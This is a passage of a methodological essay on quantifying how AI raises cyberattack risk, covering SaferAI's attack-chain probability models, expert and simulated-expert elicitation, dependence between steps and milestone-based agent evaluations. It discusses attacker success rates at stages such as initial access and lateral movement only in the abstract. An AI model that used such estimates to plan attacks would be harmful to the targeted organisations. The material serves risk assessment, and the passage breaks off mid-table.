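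Even when every step is necessary, multiplying success rates that are conditioned only on the previous step can give the wrong answer. Suppose that half of all targets have a weakness that guarantees success at steps 1 and 3, that both steps always fail on the other targets, and that step 2 succeeds half the time regardless of the target. The probability of passing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because an attacker who passes step 1 is certain to pass step 3. But P(s3 | s2) is only 0.5, since success at step 2 doesn't depend on the weakness. Conditioning on the previous step alone therefore gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, half the correct answer.

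The argument does hold if "passed step 2" means "reached step 2 and passed it". Write r1, r2 and r3 for events defined in this way. Nobody can reach step 2 without passing step 1, so r2 can happen only if r1 has happened, and

P(r3 | r2) = P(r3 | r1, r2)

Each event is contained in the one before it. In the example, everyone who has reached and passed step 2 has a weak target, so P(r3 | r2) is 1 and the product is 0.25, which is correct.

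Whether SaferAI's multiplication is valid therefore depends on how the experts understood the question. An expert who pictures an intrusion in progress will probably assume that everything up to that point has worked. But Murray and colleagues say that the order of the list needn't match the order of the attack. For example, command and control comes after collection in the list, though an intruder may need it before collecting anything. An expert who is told only that collection succeeded might conclude that command and control must have worked and answer nearly 100%. Another might give the ordinary success rate for command and control. The right answer depends on whether the estimate for collection already allowed for a loss of contact. Telling experts to assume that every step higher in the list has succeeded would remove the ambiguity.

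The networks also contain no estimate of what happens after a failed step. This doesn't affect the end-to-end probability, since a failure is assumed to end the attack. But the networks can't be used to find the chance of passing one step after failing another, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

### AND, OR and CHOICE

When an attacker has several techniques for the same step, SaferAI combines them with one of three rules. In the table, technique A succeeds with probability 0.6 and technique B with probability 0.4, independently of each other.

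| Rule | When it applies | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | P(A) · P(B) | 0.24 |
| OR | One is enough, and the attacker can try both | P(A) + P(B) − P(A) · P(B) | 0.76 |
| CHOICE | One is enough, but the attacker can try only one | w · P(A) + (1 − w) · P(B) | 0.50 if w = 0.5 |

For OR, the last term removes the cases in which both techniques work, which the sum counts twice. With more than two techniques, it is easier to work out the chance that they all fail and subtract it from 1:

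P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pm)

SaferAI describes CHOICE only in words. The formula here is the average success rate of attackers who pick technique A with probability w. If they all know that A is the better technique, w is 1 and the average is 0.6. CHOICE typically applies when an attacker would risk exposure by trying a second technique after the first has failed. OR would give 0.76 in that case, which is too high even for an attacker who always picks the better technique.

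Arguments that an attacker could succeed by "any of these routes" overstate the probability of success if they apply the OR formula to routes that share a step. Suppose an attacker has to pass a first step with probability 0.6 and can then take either of two independent routes, each with a probability of 0.5. Each complete path has a probability of 0.3, and applying OR to the two paths gives 0.51. But a failure at the first step blocks both routes, so the correct probability is 0.6 times the 0.75 probability that at least one route works, or 0.45. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating any shared steps separately.

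Models of this type often include a "leak", a small probability that the attacker succeeds by an unlisted method. SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity. With a leak of 0.1, the OR result in the table would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.78 instead of 0.76. The difference is larger when the listed techniques are unlikely to succeed. For example, two techniques with a 5% chance each give about 0.10 without the leak and 0.19 with it.

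### From best guesses to distributions

SaferAI converts each best guess and range into a probability distribution so that a computer can draw samples from it. For probabilities, it uses the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the mode, or peak, is (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) if both parameters are greater than 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6.

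The fit is only approximate, because a beta distribution has two parameters and can't always match all three numbers an expert gives. For example, a beta distribution that peaks at exactly 50% has to be symmetrical, so it can't match the range of 20% to 90% for execution in the baseline table.

The distributions matter because experts tend to report the most likely value, which can be quite different from the mean. Privilege escalation has a most likely value of 70% and a range that extends much further below that value than above it. A beta distribution with α = 2.4 and β = 1.6, which roughly describes this estimate, peaks at 0.7 but has a mean of 0.6. For nine such steps, multiplying the peaks gives 0.040, while multiplying the means gives 0.010. An analyst who multiplied the experts' best guesses would overstate the expected probability by a factor of four.

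The ransomware model shows a difference in the same direction. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely values for the nine steps multiply to 11%, but the simulated distribution of the end-to-end probability peaks at 1.6%, with 90% of it between 0.4% and 15%. The peak isn't a good single estimate either, because the distribution's long upper tail puts the average well above it. The range is more informative, and its upper end is more than 30 times its lower end, even though many of the individual estimates seem reasonably precise.

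### Sampling one expert at a time

SaferAI combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which uses many random draws to estimate the spread of possible results. In each run, the program picks one expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. It does 100,000 runs for the simulated experts described below.

Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves the connection between that person's estimates, which averaging stage by stage loses, as it did for the optimistic and pessimistic reviewers of AI takeover. If one expert puts each of two steps at 0.8 and another puts both at 0.4, the product of the means is 0.36, while the mean of the experts' own products is 0.40. The two are related by

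mean of XY = mean of X · mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how much X and Y rise and fall together, and is 0.04 here. If the program picked an expert at random separately for each step, it would often multiply 0.8 by 0.4, a combination neither expert believes in, and the average would fall back to 0.36. Mixing experts would also lower the estimated total risk if the expert who expects high success rates also expects more attackers.

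This method still misses correlations within one expert's uncertainty. An expert might think it equally likely that AI does or doesn't help attackers, and give each of two steps a success rate of 0.8 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. The two rates should then rise and fall together, making their average product 0.40. The program draws them separately, so it gets 0.36. Adding a shared parent node or a copula, which links separate distributions, would solve this, but the team chose not to use either in its cyber models.

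For a single expert with independent draws, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so simulation adds information about the spread without changing the expected value. The spread shows uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not variation from year to year. For the ransomware model with the AI of October 2025, 90% of the simulated averages lie between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. Actual yearly losses could vary more, since a few very large attacks may account for much of the damage in a bad year.

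### What the nine models found

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the others, SaferAI used five simulated experts, copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 given descriptions of different cybersecurity professionals. The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware model so that the team could compare the two sets.

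The AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was for the amateur with fraudulent invoices. Expected losses rose again at the saturated level. The probability that a single attack succeeds also rose in seven models, though not the same seven. More skilled attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than beginners.

AI lowered the expected loss in two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. For example, a PERT distribution from 5 to 100 attackers with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of about 24. If the range narrows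 to 5 to 20, the mean drops to about 11. An apparent fall in risk may therefore come partly from the way the estimates were given. The same effect would hide some of the increase in the other models, so the finding that AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models is weak evidence about where AI helps attackers.

For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Multiplication can produce such a large gap because three quantities that are each 70% lower reduce the total by a factor of 37, while probabilities that are 6% lower at each of six steps reduce it by less than a third.

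The human estimates aren't a firm standard either. One expert estimated a value for the AI-assisted case that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts made a different error, sometimes predicting less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they were told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

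*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers some support for using simulated experts. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, simulated panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the true results, and the estimates improved as the panels received more evidence. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee correct probabilities. A panel that halved every true probability would have a perfect correlation, but its product for nine steps would be 1/512 of the true value. Benchmark results are also much easier to check than success rates against real companies, for which there is little public data. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

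### Which factor gets the credit

When several factors increase at once, their contributions to the total are hard to separate because they depend on the order in which we count them. Suppose AI doubles the probability of success and raises the number of attempts by half, which triples the risk. If we count the probability first, it adds 100% of the original risk and the extra attempts add another 100%. If we count the attempts first, they add 50% and the higher probability adds 150%.

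Shapley values, which come from game theory, settle this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of the risk. Because the risk is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and changing a factor from its baseline value Bi to its new value Ui always adds the same amount:

log Ui − log Bi = log(Ui / Bi)

The other factors don't appear in this difference, so it is the same in every order and needs no averaging. The Shapley value is the logarithm of the factor's own gain. In the example, the doubled probability gets log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the credit, and the extra attempts get 37%. If a factor falls, its value is negative. The team divides each Shapley value by the sum of their absolute values to compare different models.

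A step whose success rate rises from 1% to 2% therefore gets as much credit as one that rises from 40% to 80%. This is correct for a product, but it identifies the steps that AI changes most, not the steps that remain hardest for the attacker. The calculation also uses the mean of each factor separately, so it omits the covariance between factors that sampling one expert at a time preserves.

The main cause of the increase differed between models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The steps that gained the most overall were execution, impact and initial access, but the pattern varied widely, and initial access had a negative value in some models.

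### Simplifications in the models

The model has only two outcomes per step, success or failure, so it can't represent an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that make later detection more likely. If experts assume that each success leaves no traces, their estimates of success at later steps will be too high for many of the attackers who get that far.

An attacker may also use the same tactic several times. SaferAI asks for one probability that covers every use, so experts must guess how many uses there will be and how much easier each becomes after the first. If an attack needs three equally difficult moves between machines, the baseline of 65% for lateral movement implies about 87% for each move. An expert who mistakenly gave the rate for a single move would raise the end-to-end probability by a third.

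The models often set the success rate of some steps to 100%, especially the attacker's research and preparation. An attacker who fails at these never launches an attack, so the team accounts for such failures by lowering the number of attempts. But AI can also improve the quality of the preparation, and this has to be included as higher success rates at later steps. Experts who overlook it will underestimate the effect of AI.

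These models leave out defenders' reactions to AI, such as improving their security or using AI themselves. The team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, so the omission is more reasonable over a short period than a long one. If better defences cut the success rate at each of three steps by a tenth, the end-to-end probability would fall by 27%. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Effective safeguards would reduce the added risk, and the team suggests including the probability of getting around them as a further factor.

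The number of attackers in the models also doesn't depend on the probability of success, though better odds would presumably attract more people. The estimated effect of AI is therefore too small unless each expert has already allowed for this.

Finally, each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks, even if neither fits. For instance, SaferAI links the ransom negotiation to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography and may indicate how well an attacker can encrypt the victim's data. Those tasks provide very little evidence of skill in negotiation. A member of the team called the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" of the approach in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about the method. The team is working on adding other evidence, including results from cyber ranges, records of what AI agents did during tests, and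 reports of real incidents.

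## Dependence between steps

Success rates measured one step at a time do not determine how often the steps succeed together. An evaluator may know that attackers pass step C 50% of the time and step D 70% of the time, but not whether both successes tend to happen against the same targets. SaferAI's experts use their own judgement to estimate the conditional probabilities. An analyst who has only marginal probabilities must either assume independence or accept a range of possible joint probabilities.

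### Bounds on the end-to-end probability

For n steps with marginal probabilities p1 to pn, the Fréchet bounds give the full range of possible answers:

max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

The upper bound holds because an attack that passes every step also passes the hardest one, so complete success can't be more likely than success at that step. For the lower bound, step i fails with probability 1 − pi, and the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of these probabilities. The sum can exceed the true chance because it counts an attack with two failures twice. It equals n − (p1 + … + pn), and subtracting it from 1 gives the lower bound, or zero if the result is negative.

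In the chain A to E, the rates add up to 3.8, which is less than 4, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is C's rate, 0.5. The step rates are therefore consistent with any end-to-end probability from 0 to 0.5, and the product, 0.227, is only one value in that range.

Both ends of the range are possible. If 1,000 attacks all continued through the five steps even after a failure, the steps would fail 100, 200, 500, 300 and 100 times, or 1,200 times in total. That is enough to stop every attack if the failures are spread out. But all the failures could also fall within the 500 attacks that fail at step C, and then the other 500 attacks would succeed.

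The range is narrow only if the steps are very reliable. For ten steps with equal rates, it looks like this:

| Rate at every step | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.8 |

The product is much closer to the lower bound in each row, so assuming independence can understate the probability by far more percentage points than it can overstate it. Weakest-link rules instead use the upper bound as the estimate.

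### Common causes

Dependence is positive if success at one step makes success at another more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely. A common cause usually produces positive dependence. Suppose that an attack has five steps, and that half of all targets are weak, with a success rate of 0.9 at every step, while the other half are strong, with a rate of 0.1. The average rate at each step is 0.5, so an analyst who assumes independence gets 0.5^5, or 0.03. The true probability is

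0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 0.30

which is more than nine times as high. The conditional probabilities explain the difference:

| Step | Weak targets among attacks that reach it | Success rate among those attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 0.90 |

Most attacks on strong targets fail at the first step, so the attacks that reach later steps are almost all on weak targets. The hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) therefore falls as the attack proceeds, even though no single target gets easier.

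In general, if the success rate p varies from target to target,

mean of p^n ≥ (mean of p)^n

For n of 2 or more, the curve of p^n bends upwards and never goes below its tangent at the mean rate, m, so p^n is at least m^n + n·m^(n−1)·(p − m). When we average over all targets, the last term disappears because the average of p − m is zero, so the average of p^n is at least m^n. The two are equal only if every target has the same rate. For two steps, the difference is the variance of p. In the example, the variance is 0.16, so the chance of passing both steps is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

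Small differences between targets matter more in long chains. If half of all targets have a per-step success rate of 0.85 and half have 0.95, ten steps succeed with probability 0.40, compared with 0.35 if every target had the average rate of 0.9. Over 32 steps, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.03.

The inequality requires the steps to be independent for any given target. A target's success rate may differ between steps, as long as targets that are easier at one step are never harder at another. Otherwise, the product of the average rates can be too high. For example, if one kind of target has rates of 0.9 and 0.1 at two steps and an equally common kind has rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the average rate at each step is 0.5, but the chance of passing both steps is 0.09 rather than 0.25.

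If both conditions hold for the chain A to E, the product becomes the lower bound and the range narrows to between 0.227 and 0.5. Positive correlation between each pair of steps isn't enough to guarantee this lower bound. For example, three steps could each succeed 40% of the time, with every attack passing either exactly two of them or none. Each pair would then succeed together 20% of the time, more than the 16% expected under independence, but no attack would pass all three.

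A common cause also affects which defences work best. In the five-step example, the average step rate falls from 0.5 to 0.45 whether the weak targets' rate drops from 0.9 to 0.8 or the strong targets' rate drops from 0.1 to 0. But the first change cuts the end-to-end probability from 0.30 to 0.16, while the second has almost no effect on it.

An evaluator who wants a safe upper limit can multiply caps on the steps' success rates instead of averages. The guarantees that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove require each cap to hold after every possible history. By the chain rule, the product of such caps is at least as high as the end-to-end probability. In the example, each cap is 0.9, the rate on weak targets, so the limit is 0.59. This is about twice the true value, but unlike the 0.03 from averages, it is not too low.

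### Sources of dependence

| Source | Dependence | Error from multiplying the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Some targets have weak defences throughout | Positive | Too low |
| Some attackers have an abler model or more skill | Positive | Too low |
| Information from one step helps at a later one | Positive | Too low |
| Alerts accumulate as the attack goes on | Negative | Too high |
| A fast method at one step makes the next harder | Negative | Too high |
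| Early steps use up a limited budget of time or money | Negative | Too high |

A common cause creates dependence between steps only if it varies or is unknown. If every attacker uses the same model and the evaluator tested that model, each step's measured rate already reflects the model's ability. The model's ability does create dependence if some attackers have a better model, or if the test failed to bring out everything the model can do. In the second case, all the measured rates are likely to be too low.

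Reused information works differently, because success at one step directly changes the chances of success at another. Suppose step B sometimes reveals a password that is useful at D. If D succeeds 80% of the time after a success at B and 30% of the time after a failure, its marginal probability of success is still 0.7. But every attacker who reaches D has passed B, so the correct factor for D is 0.8, and the end-to-end probability rises from 0.227 to 0.259.

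Alerts can have a larger effect in the opposite direction. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time when defenders suspect nothing, multiplying the rates gives a 59% chance that the attack succeeds. But if each successful step has a 20% chance of raising an alert, and an alert lowers the success rate of all later steps to 50%, the attack succeeds only 33% of the time. A test without active defenders would not measure this drop.

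Testing steps separately can also overstate an agent's chance of completing them in sequence, because the best method for one step may make the next step harder. Suppose a quick method passes the first step 90% of the time but leaves the agent with a 50% chance at the second, while a careful method passes 70% of the time and leaves an 80% chance. If the evaluator tests the first step alone, the agent does best to use the quick method, which passes 90% of the time. A separate test of the second step, starting from a position as good as the one the careful method leaves, would give 80%. Multiplying the two results gives 72%, but neither method completes both steps more than 56% of the time.

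Dependence also matters when several AI agents share the work. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) multiplies the success rates of three agents in a chain, each right 85% of the time, to get a 61% chance that the final answer is correct. Mittal calls independence an idealization, because agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. If they do, 61% is too low. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 55% to 85% (the Fréchet bounds), and it is 85% if the agents always fail together. Shared failures reduce accuracy if the three agents instead vote on a single answer. A majority vote would be right 94% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 85% of the time if they all made the same errors.

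### Barriers that fail together

To the defender, each step of an attack is a barrier, and the attacker passes the step when the barrier fails. The attack succeeds exactly when every barrier fails, so barriers that tend to fail together favour the attacker. Correlation also makes it more common for every barrier to hold, but this does not help the defender, who needs only one to hold.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. If two pumps each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. But a flood or a maintenance mistake could disable both at once. The beta-factor model divides the failure probability Q of each pump into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable every pump, and the rest comes from independent causes:

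P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With β = 0.1, the result is 0.0011, eleven times the figure under independence. Adding a third pump changes the exponent to 3 but lowers the result only to 0.0010, whereas with independent failures it would be 0.000001. When common causes account for most of the risk, adding more of the same equipment barely improves safety.

The formula is an approximation for rare failures, and the success rates of attack steps are often high. For these it is better to write c for the probability that a shared weakness defeats every barrier, and q for the rate at which each barrier fails otherwise:

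P(all) = c + (1 − c) · q^n

Suppose that five barriers each fail half the time and that shared weaknesses account for a fifth of that failure probability. Then c is 0.1, q is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.12, compared with 0.03 if the barriers failed independently. In the chain A to E, the same c raises the end-to-end probability only from 0.227 to 0.264, because several of the barriers are already weak.

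The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables all the barriers or none. Later models used in the nuclear industry, such as the alpha-factor model, estimate separately how often two, three or more components fail together. These models seem to fit attacks better, since a company's bad habits will usually weaken only some of its defences.

AI safeguards also add less protection when they fail together. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven ways such techniques can fail. They point out that if all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. Similarly, three misuse filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests let through one in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same requests.

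### Dependence levels in THERP

For mistakes by human operators, nuclear risk analysts have long used the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. The analyst starts with k, the probability of failing a task if earlier tasks have no influence on it. If the operator has failed the previous task, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and uses its formula instead of k:

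| Level | Probability of failure after a failure | If k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)·k, where a is the degree of dependence and equals 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When k is small, the result depends mostly on a, so choosing the level of dependence matters more than estimating k carefully.

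An operator's failure corresponds to a barrier's failure in an attack, so the formulas work for attack chains if we replace k with the step success rate. In the chain A to E, the end-to-end probability is 0.248 with low dependence between consecutive steps, 0.289 with moderate dependence, 0.491 with high dependence and 0.9 with complete dependence.

The last two results are impossible if 0.5 is C's success rate across all attacks. The 0.9 is above the upper bound of 0.5. The 0.491 is below that bound, but it implies that 61% of attacks pass A, B and C, although only 50% pass C.

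*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) describes the same defect. In its example, one event has a probability of 70% and another 4%, so the probability of both happening can't exceed 4%. Yet THERP's formula puts that probability at 6% for low dependence and 70% for complete dependence.

They also object that THERP doesn't allow for negative dependence, since an operator who fails to start one pump may become more likely to start the next one correctly. Their alternative places high dependence halfway between independence and the Fréchet bound, intermediate dependence a quarter of the way and low dependence an eighth, with matching levels for negative dependence. For an attacker who has passed C, for example, the chance of passing D is 0.7 under independence and can range from 0.4 to 1. High positive dependence would make it 0.85, and high negative dependence would make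 it 0.55.

THERP's values for a have little support. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that they never had a documented technical basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park estimate a from experiments instead. If w people failed the first task and m of those also failed the second, then

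a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

They applied this to students who practised starting up a reactor on a simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates of a ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's values for low and moderate dependence.

These estimates are very uncertain. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and one of the estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed both tasks. Yang and Park set k to 0.001, a standard value from another method, because they couldn't measure it without the influence of earlier tasks. If the students' true k was higher, part of the apparent dependence is just a high error rate. For a pair in which a quarter of the students who failed the first task also failed the second, the estimate of a is 25%, but with k = 0.1 it would be 17%.

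Newer guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, relies less on fixed levels. Analysts first identify how two failures are related. Unless the failures are independent or completely dependent, analysts can then model how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. The same approach would suit attack chains, because it is easier to discuss whether success at step C gives the attacker a password than whether the dependence between steps C and D is "moderate".

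### The spread behind an average pass rate

AI evaluations usually report an average pass rate over many tasks, which doesn't show how much the rate varies between them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent passes one task 20% of the time and another 80%. If the first comes up three times as often as the second, the average pass rate is 35%.

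Suppose the agent has to pass the same task five times in a row. Multiplying before averaging, as with weak and strong targets, gives the correct probability, 0.082. Raising the average to the fifth power gives 0.005, about one-sixteenth as much. The steps in a real attack chain are different tasks, so the example applies only if whatever makes one step easy also makes the others easy.

An evaluator who runs each task once can't measure this spread. An average pass rate of 0.35 could mean that the agent always passes 35% of the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it has a 35% chance on every task. Two independent runs per task are enough to distinguish these cases. In the example, the agent passes both runs with probability 0.19, compared with 0.1225 if every task had a pass rate of 0.35. The difference, 0.0675, is the variance of the pass rate between tasks.

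Extra runs on the same tasks can't replace extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks whose true success rates varied widely. The standard error of the average was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as if each came from a different task would have given 0.025, making the result look almost three times as precise as it is. An evaluator who runs an attack chain hundreds of times against one simulated company therefore learns very little about how companies differ.

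Random error in measured rates can also look like real differences between tasks. Suppose every task has a true success rate of 0.5 and an evaluator runs each one ten times. The chance of five passes in a row is 0.031. But if the evaluator raises each measured rate to the fifth power and averages the results, the expected answer is 0.067, because tasks with lucky results raise the average by more than unlucky ones lower it. The estimator that Milletarì and Kundu recommend avoids this bias by calculating, for each task, the share of all possible sets of five runs in which every run passed. For a task with five passes in ten runs, that share is 1 in 252. Multiplying rates from separate tests of different steps doesn't have this problem, because independent errors cancel on average.

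The average pass rate can also rise while the agent gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b, a Chinese open-weight model, before and after further training on business tasks. On 104 banking tasks, the average pass rate rose from 0.48 to 0.62, but the observed rate fell on 28 of them. Some of these declines were probably due to chance. Still, if every step in a chain must succeed, a large drop at one step can outweigh gains at all the others.

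### Data for estimating dependence

To estimate dependence, evaluators need results for different steps on the same targets. Suppose they test C and D once each on 100 targets, starting D from a prepared position even where C failed:

| | D passes | D fails |
|---|---|---|
| C passes | 45 | 5 |
| C fails | 25 | 25 |

The marginal probabilities are still 0.5 and 0.7, but D's success rate is 0.9 on targets where C passed and 0.5 where C failed. If the steps were independent, both would pass on about 35 targets, give or take two or three, so a result of 45 is strong evidence of dependence. With ten targets, a difference of the same proportion could easily be due to chance.

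This one joint measurement narrows the Fréchet bounds for the whole chain. C and D together count as a single step with a rate of 0.45, which leaves four steps whose rates add to 3.05. The end-to-end probability must lie between 0.05 and 0.45, instead of between 0 and 0.5. If A, B and E are independent of each other and of the combined step, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.29.

Evaluators also need to vary any factor that might affect success at several steps, such as the target or the model. Tests of one model on one target can't show dependence caused by differences between targets or models. Published results would be much more useful for studying dependence if they listed the outcome of every run with its target, model and step, because readers can't recover individual outcomes from averages.

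Joint results don't show why the steps are dependent, and the reason affects how well a defence would work. D's success rate of 0.9 after C succeeds could be due to C revealing a password, or to both steps being easy on badly run networks. Changing the password between the two steps would lower D's rate in the first case but not in the second. Evaluators could test for the first case by giving the agent the password on targets where C had failed. If D's rate there rose from 0.5 to about 0.9, the password would explain the dependence.

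## Testing each step from a prepared start

An evaluator uses a prepared start when, for example, they give an agent a password that it failed to find. Prepared starts ensure that every step gets enough trials. But the evaluator chooses the starting position, and the agent might never have reached it alone or might have reached the goal by another route.

### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in 2024 to estimate how often an agent would complete tasks that it almost never completes in tests. Estimating this from full runs would take too long, because an agent with success probability p needs an average of 1/p runs to succeed once.

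*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method applies the chain rule of probability to measured success rates. The agent must pass the milestones in a fixed order. The evaluator measures the agent's success rate from the start of each milestone, then multiplies these rates to estimate the probability that it completes the whole task.

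Phuong and colleagues started the agent from a "golden" solution, in which a person had written out the correct earlier steps. Højmark and colleagues instead saved the agent's own successful attempts at each milestone and started each new attempt at the next milestone from one of these, picked at random. They also saved the number of messages the agent had left, so the new attempt continued with that number instead of a full allowance.

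A few passes in 100 attempts leave a milestone's true success rate quite uncertain, so the method also gives an upper bound on the success rate for the whole task. The evaluator describes each milestone's success rate by a beta distribution with parameters α and β. After k passes in N attempts, these become α + k and β + N − k. Multiplying the milestones' uncertain rates gives a distribution for the whole task's success rate, and the bound is its 97.5% quantile. If α and β both start at 1 and the agent passes each of two milestones 5 times in 100, the mean estimate is 0.35% and the bound is about 0.85%. A test of 100 full runs without a success would give a bound of 3.6%.

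If the agent fails every attempt at a milestone, the estimated success rate for that milestone depends largely on the starting values of α and β. After 100 failures, the estimate is about 1% if both start at 1, but 0.1% if both start at 0.1.

### Why milestones reduce random error

Most full runs test only the early milestones. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so the agent completes the task 1 time in 400. Of 100 full runs, about 95 will fail at the first milestone and only about five will reach the second. The milestone method tests each milestone 100 times, which takes no more work than about 100 complete runs because each trial covers only part of the task.

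A rate p measured in N trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance, (1/p − 1)/N. When we multiply independent estimates, their relative variances approximately add up, so the two methods compare as follows:

full runs: (1/p − 1) / N

milestones: [(1/p1 − 1) + … + (1/pn − 1)] / N

In the example, these are 399/N and 38/N. For N = 100, the exact variance is 9.6 times lower with milestones. At a true rate of 0.25%, this reduces the standard error from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

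Højmark and colleagues prove that using milestones never increases the variance. If xi is 1/pi − 1, then 1/p − 1 equals (1 + x1)…(1 + xn) − 1, because p is the product of the milestone rates. Multiplying this out gives the sum of the xi plus terms that can't be negative.

The gain is large only when success is rare. For the chain A to E, with 100 trials per step, the standard error falls only from 4.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Adding milestones also has diminishing returns. Dividing the 1-in-400 task into eight equally hard milestones instead of two would cut the variance by about another factor of four, but going from eight to 16 would change it little.

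### Subset simulation and multilevel splitting

Engineers estimate the probability of rare failures in much the same way. In subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, they express a very small failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. At each stage, they generate new examples by making random changes to examples that have already reached that stage.

Multilevel splitting is closer to what Højmark and colleagues did. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a procedure in which the simulator saves the full state of a run whenever the run reaches the next level. The simulator then starts new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh randomness, and multiplies the shares that reach each level. The levels may be fixed in advance or adaptive. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026)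 explains that in the adaptive version, the program typically keeps a fixed fraction of the runs, those that have got furthest, and sets the next level accordingly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds on this version.

Under ideal conditions, multilevel splitting gives the right answer on average. This requires the levels to be thresholds on a single measure of progress, so that every run that reaches the top crosses all of them. An agent may complete a task without passing every milestone, because a person chose the milestones based on one way of doing the task.

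Splitting also works poorly if very few runs survive a level, because all later runs then descend from the same few states. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor work. A hundred more attempts from those seven positions are much less informative than a hundred from different positions.

### A comparison with full runs on ten tasks

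Højmark and colleagues tested the accuracy of the milestone method on ten tasks that were easy enough for them to measure success rates directly from full runs. The tasks involved running code, using a terminal and solving puzzles, and the team adapted four of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. The team did 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, and graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct result for every milestone, in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

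| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | 97.5% quantile | Full runs, strict | Full runs, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 2 | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Time to run to the Moon at marathon pace | 2 | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz number sequence | 3 | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
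| Scavenger hunt through folders | 5 | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Analysis of food sales | 2 | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
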